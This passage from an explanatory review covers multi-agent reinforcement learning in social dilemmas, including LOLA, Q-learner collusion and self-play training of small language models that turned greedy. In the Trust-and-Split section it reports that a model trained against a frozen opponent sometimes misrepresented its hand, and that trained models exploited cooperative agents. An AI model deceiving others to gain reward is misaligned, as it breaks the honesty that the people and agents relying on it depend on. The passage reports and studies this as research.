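Two decades later, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared naive policy gradients with a new method, LOLA, in the same game. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and its victim −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. At the paper's discount factor of 0.96, cooperating with a reactive opponent raises a player's discounted return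 only if the opponent's degree of reciprocity is above about 0.52.

Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Foerster and colleagues ran the training 50 times with exact gradients and 50 times with gradients estimated from batches of 4,000 games.

| Pair | Gradient | Tit-for-tat score | Average reward per round |
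|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| Naive | Estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| LOLA | Estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The naive pairs learned to defect in every situation. They still scored about a fifth on tit-for-tat, probably because always-defect and tit-for-tat both defect after a defection. The rewards rule out the possibility that a fifth of the pairs cooperated. If one pair in five had earned −1 and the rest −2, the average would have been −1.8 and the results would have varied a lot between runs, but the standard deviation with estimated gradients was 0.00.

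Foerster and colleagues describe this result as consistent with Sandholm and Crites. Clear cooperation was rare in both experiments, but the older players used Q-learning and their results were much more varied. Badjatiya and colleagues provide closer support, since their independent policy-gradient learners also ended in mutual defection.

LOLA changes what a player tries to maximize. Instead of its reward $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ against the opponent's current weights $\theta^2$, a LOLA player improves its reward against the weights that the opponent will have after one more naive update. For small updates, this adds a term to the naive gradient, proportional to

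$$\left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{T} \nabla_{\theta^1} \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

The factor on the left is how a change in the opponent's weights would affect the player's own reward. The rest of the expression is how the player's weights affect the direction of the opponent's next update. Their product favours behaviour from which the opponent will learn something that benefits the player.

LOLA's extra term would not produce cooperation in a single round. With the payoffs used here, the opponent gains 1 by defecting whatever the player does, so the player can't influence the opponent's next update and the term is zero. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the term would favour defection, because cooperating increases what the opponent gains by defecting. In the repeated game, however, the player can change the opponent's incentives by reciprocating. The more the player's cooperation depends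 on the opponent's, the less the opponent gains by defecting, and the less its next update shifts it towards defection. LOLA includes this effect in the player's own update, and most LOLA pairs learned to play tit-for-tat.

*LOQA* (2024), which presents a later method, traces the idea of opponent shaping to LOLA. Shaping also helped both players when only one of them used it. With exact gradients, a LOLA player earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54, while two naive learners earned −1.99 each. Two LOLA players earned −1.04 each. A player therefore did better with LOLA than with naive learning whichever method its opponent used, so two selfish designers choosing between these methods would not face a social dilemma. A more elaborate version, which assumed that its opponent was using LOLA, earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than ordinary LOLA did.

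*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as inconsistent because each LOLA player treats its opponent as a naive learner, so when two of them meet, both are wrong. Meulemans and colleagues found that this can greatly affect the outcome, using an improved version of LOLA that can look several updates ahead. Players that looked a few updates ahead learned to cooperate, but when they looked many ahead, both received low rewards. The cause was extortion rather than unconditional defection. When the researchers froze a strategy learned with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the naive learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms. Two such extortionists did badly against each other. With only a few steps of look-ahead, the imagined opponent stays close to the real one, which is hard to exploit, so the player learns to cooperate with it.

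Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA with small neural networks in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can, they average zero. Naive learners took coins of either colour. When two LOLA learners played each other, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the opponent's weights from its behaviour, as they would usually have to outside a simulation.

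### When defecting takes skill

To defect in the Coin Game, a player has to learn to find the other player's coins and reach them, rather than just choose a move called "defect". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied social dilemmas in which cooperation and defection are policies carried out over many moves. Their agents were independent deep Q-networks, Q-learners that use a neural network instead of a table.

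In the game Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a while. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other player lets the shooter collect apples alone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if hits removed a rival for a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful. These differences emerged early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later in training, it nearly always rose.

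To check whether this was a social dilemma, the researchers took peaceful policies from the settings with plentiful apples and aggressive policies from the harsher settings, and played them against each other. When the resulting payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, agents learned to leave each other alone. This is consistent with the theory, because an agent gains nothing by removing a rival when apples are that plentiful.

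In Gathering, agents that valued future rewards more highly were more aggressive, which is the opposite of what happens in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Shooting a rival in Gathering takes time now but brings more apples later, so defecting requires patience.

Larger networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves chase prey and a capture earns a larger reward when both are nearby. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents have to learn. A larger network helps with the harder behaviour, which is defecting in Gathering, because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and cooperating in Wolfpack, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In the language-model experiments, an agent defects in the IPD by writing one letter, and bidding the maximum for every item requires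 no bargaining skill, so a lack of skill is unlikely to have held back greedy behaviour there.

### How a Q-learner can climb out of defection

The strongest result in the other direction is a proof in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, that a Q-learner in self-play can go from always defecting to Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift). Both players use the same Q-table and remember one round. In the main example, players receive 3.6 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3.8 and the cooperator 1.8. The discount factor is 0.6.

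The simplest case has no exploration. Suppose that both players have just defected and that the table starts with these values:

| Outcome of last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 6 | 6.5 |
| Both cooperated | 7 | 8 |

Defecting also has the higher estimate after rounds in which the players made different moves, so the learner begins as an always-defect player. Both copies defect and receive 2 every round. Receiving 2 forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 6.5 towards 5. The estimate for cooperating stays at 6 because neither copy cooperates, so neither updates this estimate. Once the estimate for defecting drops below 6, both copies cooperate in the same round and receive 3.6.

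After mutual cooperation, defecting still has the higher estimate, so the two copies alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Starting from the defection, this is worth (2 + 0.6 × 3.6)/(1 − 0.6²) = 6.5, so the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 8 towards 6.5. When it drops below 7, the estimate for cooperating, both copies begin to cooperate after mutual cooperation as well as after mutual defection. They now receive 3.6 every round, which is worth 9, so the estimate for cooperating rises from 7 towards 9 and they keep cooperating. They would still defect after a round in which their moves differed, so their strategy is Pavlov.

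The starting estimates must be optimistic, within limits. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must be above 5, or the players never leave the always-defect strategy, and the proof also requires it to be below 6.5. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between 6.5 and 9, and above the starting estimate for defecting after mutual defection. In simulations that broke one of these conditions, the players did not reach Pavlov.

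Training a learner against an opponent that moves at random is a practical way to produce optimistic value estimates. Because the opponent cooperates half the time, the learner estimates the value of defecting at 7.25 and of cooperating at 7.05, both well above the 5 that mutual defection brings. It therefore learns to always defect. Bertrand and colleagues trained a deep Q-network this way, then had it play against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. It reached the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 iterations.

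The result also depends on the payoffs. Pavlov can last only if the discount factor is greater than the ratio of the extra reward for exploiting a cooperator to the difference in reward between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the example this ratio is 0.2/1.6, or 0.125. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for being exploited, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, it is 2/2, or 1, which no discount factor below 1 can exceed. A player who defects against Pavlov then gets 5 followed by 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation, but gets more of it in the first round. The ratio is also 1 for the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used. The proof therefore covers a much milder dilemma than the one in which naive policy gradients failed, so the two results don't conflict.

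### Why policy gradients behave differently

The milder payoffs are only part of the reason for the difference. Without exploration, the two copies of the Q-learner always make the same move. The learner therefore receives the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, but never the higher payoff for defecting alone, which makes the game a dilemma.

Two copies of a policy-gradient learner sample their moves independently. If each cooperates 80% of the time, one defects while the other cooperates in 32% of rounds, so the learner often receives the payoff for defecting alone.

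The two methods also differ in how they treat moves they have stopped making. A Q-learner keeps its estimate of a move's value even after thousands of rounds without making that move. If mutual defection turns out worse than expected, the estimate for defecting can fall below an old, optimistic estimate for cooperating, which leads the learner to cooperate again. A policy-gradient learner of the kind used on language models stores no such estimate, so it has no comparable way to return to cooperation once it defects in every game.

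Q-learning is not cooperative in general, as the lopsided cycles and the aggressive agents in Gathering show. The proof relies on self-play, and Bertrand and colleagues left policy gradients to future work.

### What decides the outcome

Learners in these experiments needed some memory to cooperate, but one round is enough to play either tit-for-tat or Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues cite earlier work on Q-learners that have no memory and so cannot retaliate. In that work there was no stable outcome in which the learners preferred to cooperate, though partial cooperation was sometimes possible.

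The findings on exploration seem to disagree. Sandholm and Crites saw more cooperation when players explored for longer, but the proof by Bertrand and colleagues requires exploration to be rare, and no pair in their simulations cooperated when the exploration rate was held at 20%. Timing may explain the difference. Early exploration lets a learner find out what follows from each move, while exploration that never stops keeps interrupting cooperation. The deep Q-network that reached Pavlov explored a lot at first and little later.

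The choice of opponent had a more consistent effect. Naive learners cooperated with a fixed tit-for-tat player whenever they gave future rewards enough weight, and they did better against a LOLA player than against each other.

Two naive learners that start with random strategies rarely give each other a reason to cooperate, because few such strategies reciprocate strongly enough. If a reactive player's two probabilities of cooperating are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that its degree of reciprocity is above 0.52, the level needed in Foerster and colleagues' game, is about 11%. The chance that both players in a pair are above it is about 1%. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing before its first game and might start with far more reciprocity than a random strategy.

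## How language models play before this training

Copies of the same language model often cooperate with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma before being trained on it. Their cooperation rates range from almost 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the game and the wording of the prompt. How the models respond to a defection matters more for naive training than how often they cooperate.

### Copies playing each other

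In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the players in the prompt that the chance of another round was 99%, and asked them to aim for long-run reward and to reason before each move. They also varied how many past rounds the players could see.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where the moves had the neutral names Option A and Option B, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round, whether they saw one past round or eighty. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 100% to 85%. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 85% of rounds when it saw three past rounds, 36% when it saw five and 12% when it saw forty.

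The other games went worse. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a pattern the researchers call the memory curse. They suggest that one defection provokes retaliation, which then stays in the text that both players read for many rounds. When they replaced 78 of 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the record matters, not only its length. A ten-round game avoids the longest histories because it has at most nine past rounds to show, but GPT-OSS-20B had already stopped cooperating in most rounds by that length.

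Smaller models look much less cooperative in *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which compared three versions of each of seven open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The base version has learned only to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on example answers to make the second version, then train that on human preferences or other rewards to make the third. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds. The closest to the prisoner's dilemma is a three-player donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit both of the others. The table gives cooperation rates when models could see forty past rounds, averaged over the payoffs tested.

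| Model line | Base | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama/Tülu-3-8B | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Mistral/Zephyr-7B | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2-7B | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Average | 54% | 14% | 10% |

The donation game is a hard test of cooperation because a player who stops donating to punish a defector also punishes the third player, who may have done nothing wrong. Still, these numbers are inconsistent with a general claim that language models start out cooperative.

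The high base rates could also reflect a tendency to pick the first option on a list. SmolLM2's base version chose the cooperative move at least 99% of the time in five games, whatever the payoffs. But it claimed close to the minimum in the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each claim an amount of money and high claims are the cooperative ones. The same tendency could produce both results. *CoopShift* partly reuses the set-up of *The Memory Curse*, in which the first label stands for contributing in the public goods game and a later label stands for the highest claim in the Traveler's Dilemma.

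The memory curse was also stronger after fine-tuning. Across the six games with two possible moves, letting models see forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base versions, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after the last stage. Most of the change therefore happened before any preference or reward training.

### Labels, layout and reasoning

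How much of this cooperation is a response to the game, and how much to its description? Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four models play 50-round games with the 3/0/5/1 payoffs. The prompt told each model to maximize its own total payoff and to answer with one word. They then stripped away the familiar features of the game step by step. These are the first player's cooperation rates against a copy:

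| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, moves called Cooperate and Defect | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves also renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The original prompt stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium, but removing that sentence hardly changed the results. Renaming the moves ended the three larger models' steady cooperation. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with neutral labels, they cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds.

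Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured, after each layer, which move the model would favour if processing stopped there. Llama-3-8B favoured defecting for about the first three quarters of its layers, then shifted to 95% in favour of cooperating near the end, and dropped to 39% in the last layer. When the moves were called Circle and Square, the late shift disappeared. In the base version of the same model, the shift to cooperation lasted through the final layer, so the tendency to cooperate seems to come from pretraining on human text and not from later training to behave well.

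Their results contradict their claim that the size of the last-layer correction matches how the models play when they reason step by step. Llama-3-70B ended with the highest reading for cooperation of the three models examined, at 82%, but it defected in almost every round when it reasoned first.

The words Cooperate and Defect can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *The Memory Curse* cooperated just as steadily when the moves were called Option A and Option B. They also reasoned before every move, and Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated throughout, although reasoning had made its predecessor, Llama-3-70B, defect in the other experiment. The stated 99% chance of another round may explain the difference, but the two prompts differ in too many ways to be sure. Reasoning can also reduce cooperation under the *Memory Curse* prompt. In the trust game with eighty visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B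 cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it.

Even the layout of a prompt can determine whether models cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that they were strategic players who wanted to maximize their payoff. Two copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and 1 for deepseek-v3.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing the format of the game history had little effect.

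A model's "cooperative prior" is its rate of cooperation under a particular prompt, not a fixed trait, and each training run starts from the rate its own prompt produces. Piche and colleagues used single letters for the moves in their iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the 100% cooperation rates that depend on the word "Cooperate" are a poor guide to how often their models cooperated before training.

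### Do the models reciprocate?

In *The Memory Curse*, several models cooperated in 100.0% of rounds. Two tit-for-tat players, whose cooperation should survive naive training, would get the same score as two unconditional cooperators, so the score doesn't show which strategy the models were using.

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, the larger models cooperated with one another in every round. But when each played Llama-3-8B, which almost always defects in the named game, both players ended up defecting. The paper gives only a measure of distance from equilibrium, which implies that the larger model cooperated with Llama-3-8B in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average.

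If the results are taken at face value, these models cooperate about 100% of the time after the other player cooperates and at most about 6% of the time after the other player defects. Their degree of reciprocity is therefore about 0.94, well above the two thirds needed to sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

But Llama-3-8B defected almost constantly, whereas a cooperative model that is just starting to learn defects only occasionally, in otherwise friendly games. If its partner retaliates only after several defections in a row, occasional defections will earn the model more reward, and training will make them more frequent.

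Earlier studies differ on how forgiving the models are. According to *The Memory Curse*, Elif Akata and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that models could cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but often became unforgiving after a defection. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Nicolò Fontana and colleagues found in *Nicer than humans* (2025) that versions of Llama and GPT cooperated more than people typically do and forgave readily. Naive training is more likely to make these nicer models greedy if they forgive more than about a third of defections.

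Ye and colleagues found that gpt-5.2, playing against a program that always cooperated, earned 2.00 points more per round when the game was described in a table than when it was described in a paragraph. This is the largest difference possible with the 3/0/5/1 payoffs, so the model must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph. By cooperating, it passed up 2 points per round, which is the kind of missed reward that policy-gradient training finds.

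*CoopShift* asked fine-tuned models for a single decision in a public goods game, either showing or hiding the record of earlier rounds. When the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 percentage points after training on example answers and by 22 points after the last training stage. When the prompt specified that this was the final round, showing the record still lowered contributions by 16 and 12 points on average at those two stages, though the models varied widely. Nobody could retaliate after the final round, so the models were probably responding out of habit rather than calculating what the other players would do next. A partner that learns from reward loses as much when a model punishes defection out of habit as when it does so by plan.

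The models may be repeating their own moves rather than responding to their partner's. A game record contains both players' moves, and language models tend to continue patterns in text. In the Circle and Square games, Llama-3-8B's final reading gave the move that filled the record a probability of 85% to 93%. A player that repeats its own last move is not reciprocating, but against a copy of itself it can appear to return cooperation or punish defection. To distinguish repetition from reciprocity, an experimenter would need records in which the players made different moves, and would have to compare the reply to each combination.

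The models respond to what happened earlier, and some stop cooperating with a persistent defector very quickly. It is not yet known whether a small model playing with neutral labels punishes a single defection often enough to make it unprofitable.

### What earlier training has already changed

The fine-tuned models have low cooperation rates, but the documentation gives no sign that they have already been through the process behind greedy behaviour. None of the training stages that *CoopShift* lists for its seven model lines is described as training several agents against each other, each on its own reward. The stages use example answers, human preferences, mathematical problems, instructions to follow, programming tasks and code repairs. These are small open models, so the list doesn't show how companies train the models in their own products.

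This other training raised cooperation in some models and lowered it in others. DeepSeekMath learned by GRPO to solve mathematical problems, and its contributions in the public goods game dropped from 36% to 4%. Preference training raised Zephyr's contributions from 54% to 89%. One of Nemotron-Cascade's several rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded following instructions, and it raised the model's average cooperation in five games from 39% to 53%. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't make a model selfish towards other players. A drop in cooperation after training on mathematics also isn't evidence for the mechanism in social dilemmas, because that training involved no other players at whose expense the model could gain.

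A little training can also raise cooperation. *The Memory Curse* trained a low-rank adapter for Mistral-7B on written reasoning about the public goods game, selected because it took future rounds into account. With eighty visible rounds, the model's cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, neither of which was in the training data. Although the researchers selected the passages for their style of reasoning, 98% ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate unconditionally. If so, it would be easy to exploit.

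Selection by reward can favour selfish play without changing any model's weights. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for social dilemmas under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. In larger groups, the strategies written under the selfish instruction took over and welfare fell.

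Measurements before training can show which way the first updates are likely to push a model, provided they use the training prompt and include replies to isolated defections. They are less reliable for models that seem never to defect. All three studies of open models sampled moves at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely choices even more likely. With two moves to choose from, a model that would defect once in 100 rounds at a temperature of 1 defects only about once in 700 at 0.7. An experimenter could easily miss such a small tendency, but thousands of training games at the higher temperature would contain plenty of defections for the algorithm to reinforce.

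After the first updates, measurements taken before training become less and less informative about how the models play. Models that reciprocate well at first may not continue to, and the only way to find out is to train them on the game.

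## Self-play training of open-source language models on three social dilemmas

Piche and colleagues first posted their experiment in November 2025 and last revised it in November 2026. They trained four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each: Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3-8B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Gemma-3-4B from Google. Each model played both sides of a ten-round game, and naive training changed only a low-rank adapter added to its weights. Every model family ended up playing greedily in every game.

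### The three games

The first game is the IPD with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompt labels the moves A and B and lists the points for each combination, without mentioning prisoners or cooperation. It tells each player to maximize its own total points over all rounds. A player may write only the letter of its move, so it can't reason in writing first.

In the other two games, the players divide items. Each player claims some number of ten identical items. If the claims add up to ten or less, both players get what they claimed and the rest goes to waste. If the claims add up to more, the players share the items in proportion to their claims. A player who claims $x$ while the other claims $y$ therefore gets

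$$\frac{10x}{\max(10,\; x+y)}.$$

The rule comes from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues used it with small neural networks. They adapted an older negotiation game in which players took turns making offers and earned nothing if they never agreed. Without the maximum in the denominator, two players who each claimed one item would get as much as two who each claimed all ten.

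In a single round, a player does best by claiming all ten items, whatever the other player does. If the other player claims $y$ items, claiming all ten yields $100/(10+y)$ items, more than any smaller claim would. This holds even for items the player hardly values.

*Split No-Comm* is the version without communication. The players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls, and both can see what each item is worth to each of them. In one example round from Piche and colleagues, each book is worth 10 points to Alice, each hat is worth 10 to Bob, and each player values every other item at 1. If each leaves the other's favourite alone and they share the balls equally, both earn 105. If both claim everything, both earn 60. If only Alice claims everything, she earns 111.7 and Bob earns 53.3.

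*Trust-and-Split* adds private information and messages. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither player can tell from its own hand which value applies, so they exchange messages before making their claims.

The efficient split gives all ten coins to the player with the winning hand. That player earns 100 points and the other earns 0, an average of 50. If both claim all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. So when the player with the winning hand claims all ten, the other player gains 5 points by claiming ten instead of none, and the player with the winning hand loses 50.

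An equal split also gives 50 and 5. The average reward is therefore the same whether two players each claim five coins or each try to take all ten, so one has to look at a model's claims to tell whether it is greedy.

All three games have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives a player's points per round. The points for Trust-and-Split are based on the assumptions that each player has the winning hand half the time and that the cooperative player claims ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one.

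| Game | Both cooperate | Greedy against a cooperator | Cooperating against a greedy player | Both greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm (the round above) | 105 | 111.7 | 53.3 | 60 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 52.5 | 25 | 27.5 |

The temptation to defect is much weaker in the splitting games. In Trust-and-Split, a player who cooperates gives up 2.5 points per round and the other player gains 25. By the formula for reactive strategies, cooperation therefore earns more than defection if the partner's degree of reciprocity is above 0.1. The threshold is about 0.13 in the Split No-Comm round and between 1/4 and 2/3 in the IPD. Discounting raises all of these thresholds a little. If the models reciprocated even slightly in their claims, cooperation should have been easiest to maintain in the splitting games.

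### Scoring each move in a ten-round game

Piche and colleagues scored moves by comparing games that start from the same random seed. The hands or item values in round three, for example, are the same in every game of a group, but the model samples its messages and moves afresh. The advantage of what a player writes in round $t$ of game $i$ is

$$A_t^i = G_t^i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} G_t^j,$$

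where $k$ is the number of games in the group and $G_t^i = r_t^i + \gamma r_{t+1}^i + \gamma^2 r_{t+2}^i + \dots$ is the player's discounted reward from that round to the end of the game.

The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.9 in the IPD and Split No-Comm and 0.96 in Trust-and-Split. Earlier versions of the paper call the method multi-agent RLOO, after the "leave one out" average over the other games. The latest version calls it multi-agent GRPO.

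Suppose that in Trust-and-Split, Alice has the losing hand in round nine and the winning hand in round ten, and the group contains four games. In three of them, she claims nothing in round nine and Bob lets her have all the coins in round ten, so her discounted total is 0 + 0.96 × 100 = 96. In the fourth, she claims all ten coins in round nine. If Bob retaliates by claiming all ten in round ten, her total is 5 + 0.96 × 50 = 53, so her greedy claim gets an advantage of −43 and training makes it less likely. If Bob lets her have the coins anyway, her total is 101, so the greedy claim gets an advantage of +5 and training makes it more likely.

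Giving every game in the group the same hands matters because luck has a large effect on scores. When both players are greedy, the player with the winning hand scores 45 points more than the other, whereas a player with the losing hand gains only 5 points by being greedy. If the hands differed between games, the comparison would mostly measure who drew better hands.

The baseline doesn't remove all the noise. By round six, one game in the group may be friendly and another hostile. Almost any move in the friendly game then gets a positive advantage, because the player goes on to earn more than in the hostile one. These errors make individual updates less reliable, but they cancel out on average because the other games' results don't depend on that move.

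Each batch contained 128 games for the IPD and 64 for the other two dilemmas. If both players' moves count, that is 2,560 IPD moves per update. The models sampled at a temperature of 1, so a model that defected 1% of the time would produce about 26 defections per batch that training could reinforce.

### What the models learned

In the IPD, all the models started with an average reward above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and drifted down towards it. In the splitting games, the two Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would, then collapsed into greedy play. Llama and Gemma started with low rewards and went straight to greedy strategies. Greed was apparently an improvement on their poor initial play, so they missed out on the gains from cooperation without losing any cooperation they already had.

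The Qwen models may have succeeded briefly because the two roles have different stakes. Suppose that both players in Trust-and-Split begin by claiming five coins, for an average of 27.5 points. If the player with the winning hand switches to claiming ten, the coins divide 6.67 to 3.33 and the average rises to 35. If the other player then does the same, the average falls back to 27.5. The switch gains the player with the winning hand 16.7 points and the other player 1.7, so the first has ten times the incentive to make it. A model that distinguishes the two roles could therefore learn to claim ten with the winning hand first, and its average reward would rise and then fall. There would be no such peak if a model raised its claims in both roles at the same time.

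The models' claims confirm that they were greedy. In Split No-Comm, they claimed the maximum of every item, including items the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands, and then both claimed all the coins.

That combination fits the incentives. A lie can earn extra coins only if the other player adjusts its claim based on what it hears. Once both players claim ten coins whatever their hands, the messages don't affect anyone's reward, so training doesn't push the players to change them, and earlier honest reporting can persist. When Piche and colleagues instead trained a model against a frozen opponent that did adjust its claims, the model sometimes misrepresented which hand had won.

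In Trust-and-Split, at least, the trained models were greedy even against cooperators. When Piche and colleagues paired them with agents that had learned to cooperate from summed rewards, the models exploited those agents and earned the maximum reward. The models had therefore not just fallen into mutual retaliation, since a player that only retaliated would have had no reason to exploit a cooperator.

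The penalty for drifting from the original model did little to prevent this. In the two splitting games, the researchers scaled rewards down by a factor of 100, so a gain of 5 points counted as 0.05, and multiplied the penalty by 0.001. If the original model would have made the greedy claim only once in a thousand times, making it every time adds about 6.9 to the divergence, for a penalty of about 0.007. The exact penalty depends on how the software weights it, but this rough estimate suggests that even the small gain from greed with a losing hand was several times larger. The researchers applied no such penalty in the IPD.

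### Comparison with small learners

Foerster and colleagues found the same outcome for naive policy gradients in the IPD. For the splitting games, the closest comparison is the work of Duque and colleagues, who used small networks with no language and no earlier training. Each item was worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other, and both could see the values. Agents trained with PPO on their own rewards learned to claim a lot of every item, which earned them little against each other. So this result doesn't require language models, group baselines or habits learned from human text.

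The starting points are harder to compare. Piche and colleagues describe their result as a loss of cooperation "despite cooperative priors", but a starting reward above 1 in the IPD is weak evidence of a cooperative prior. Two players who toss a coin for each move earn 2.25, and their reward also falls to 1 when they learn to defect. A is both the cooperative move and the first option in the prompt, so a model with a slight preference for the first letter would look cooperative without responding to the game. The models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested no longer cooperated reliably once the moves had neutral names. Their Llama-3-8B cooperated 72% of the time when the moves were called Circle and Square, and two players cooperating at that rate would earn about 2.64.

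In the theory, the key factor is how the starting model responds to defection. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) provide this missing measurement for one small model, Gemma-2-2B, in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They needed opponents with different starting rates of cooperation, so they tried all 325 pairs of capital letters as names for the two moves. The table shows, for three of these pairs, how likely the untrained model was to cooperate in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round.

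| Letters for cooperate and defect | First round | Both cooperated | Only the model cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, K | 60% | 89% | 89% | 70% | 68% |
| N, Y | 68% | 38% | 87% | 58% | 77% |
| I, X | 12% | 21% | 75% | 34% | 24% |

Changing only the letters shifted the model's average cooperation across these five situations from about 75% with H and K to about 33% with I and X. The model showed almost no reciprocity. With H and K, it cooperated 89% of the time after cooperating itself, whether or not the other player had cooperated. After it defected, the other player's move changed its cooperation rate by only 2 percentage points. With N and Y, it was more likely to cooperate after the other player defected than after the other player cooperated.

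In the paper's version of the IPD, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 4 points instead of 5, so cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Cooperation therefore benefits a player only if the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds about a third. All three pairs are well below that. (This assumes that the paper lists the model's own move first in each outcome. If it lists the other player's first, the average degree of reciprocity is still at most 0.2.) With these labels, naive training should push the model towards defection even when it starts out cooperating three quarters of the time.

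Gemma-2-2B is smaller than the models Piche and colleagues trained, so those models may have reciprocated more. But weak reciprocity would explain why they became greedy even in the splitting games, where a little reciprocity would have been enough to deter greed. Agents gained little by claiming more, especially with a losing hand, but without retaliation nothing offset that gain.

When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed the order of the moves in the prompt, both players cooperated in about 99% of rounds at the start of training. In some runs their behaviour then stayed the same, because they so rarely tried anything else. These runs paired a naive learner with a learner trained to influence it, but the policy-gradient formula predicts the same problem for any player that almost always cooperates. The researchers solved it by adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping choices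 random, and phasing it out early in training.

Piche and colleagues also used a small entropy bonus in the IPD, but not in the other two games. The bonus makes a model less likely to stay cooperative just because it never tries defecting.

How the models became greedy also differed between games. In the IPD, where each model already knew how to write both letters, rewards declined from the start, as the theory predicts for two identical learners. In the splitting games, the models also had to learn to make sensible claims, so they became more competent and greedier together. The rise in the Qwen models' rewards shows that a naive learner can reach a better outcome without staying there. Training favors whichever next change raises a player's own reward, and when both players were doing well, the player with the losing hand could still gain by claiming more.

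### Did the models know when the game would end?

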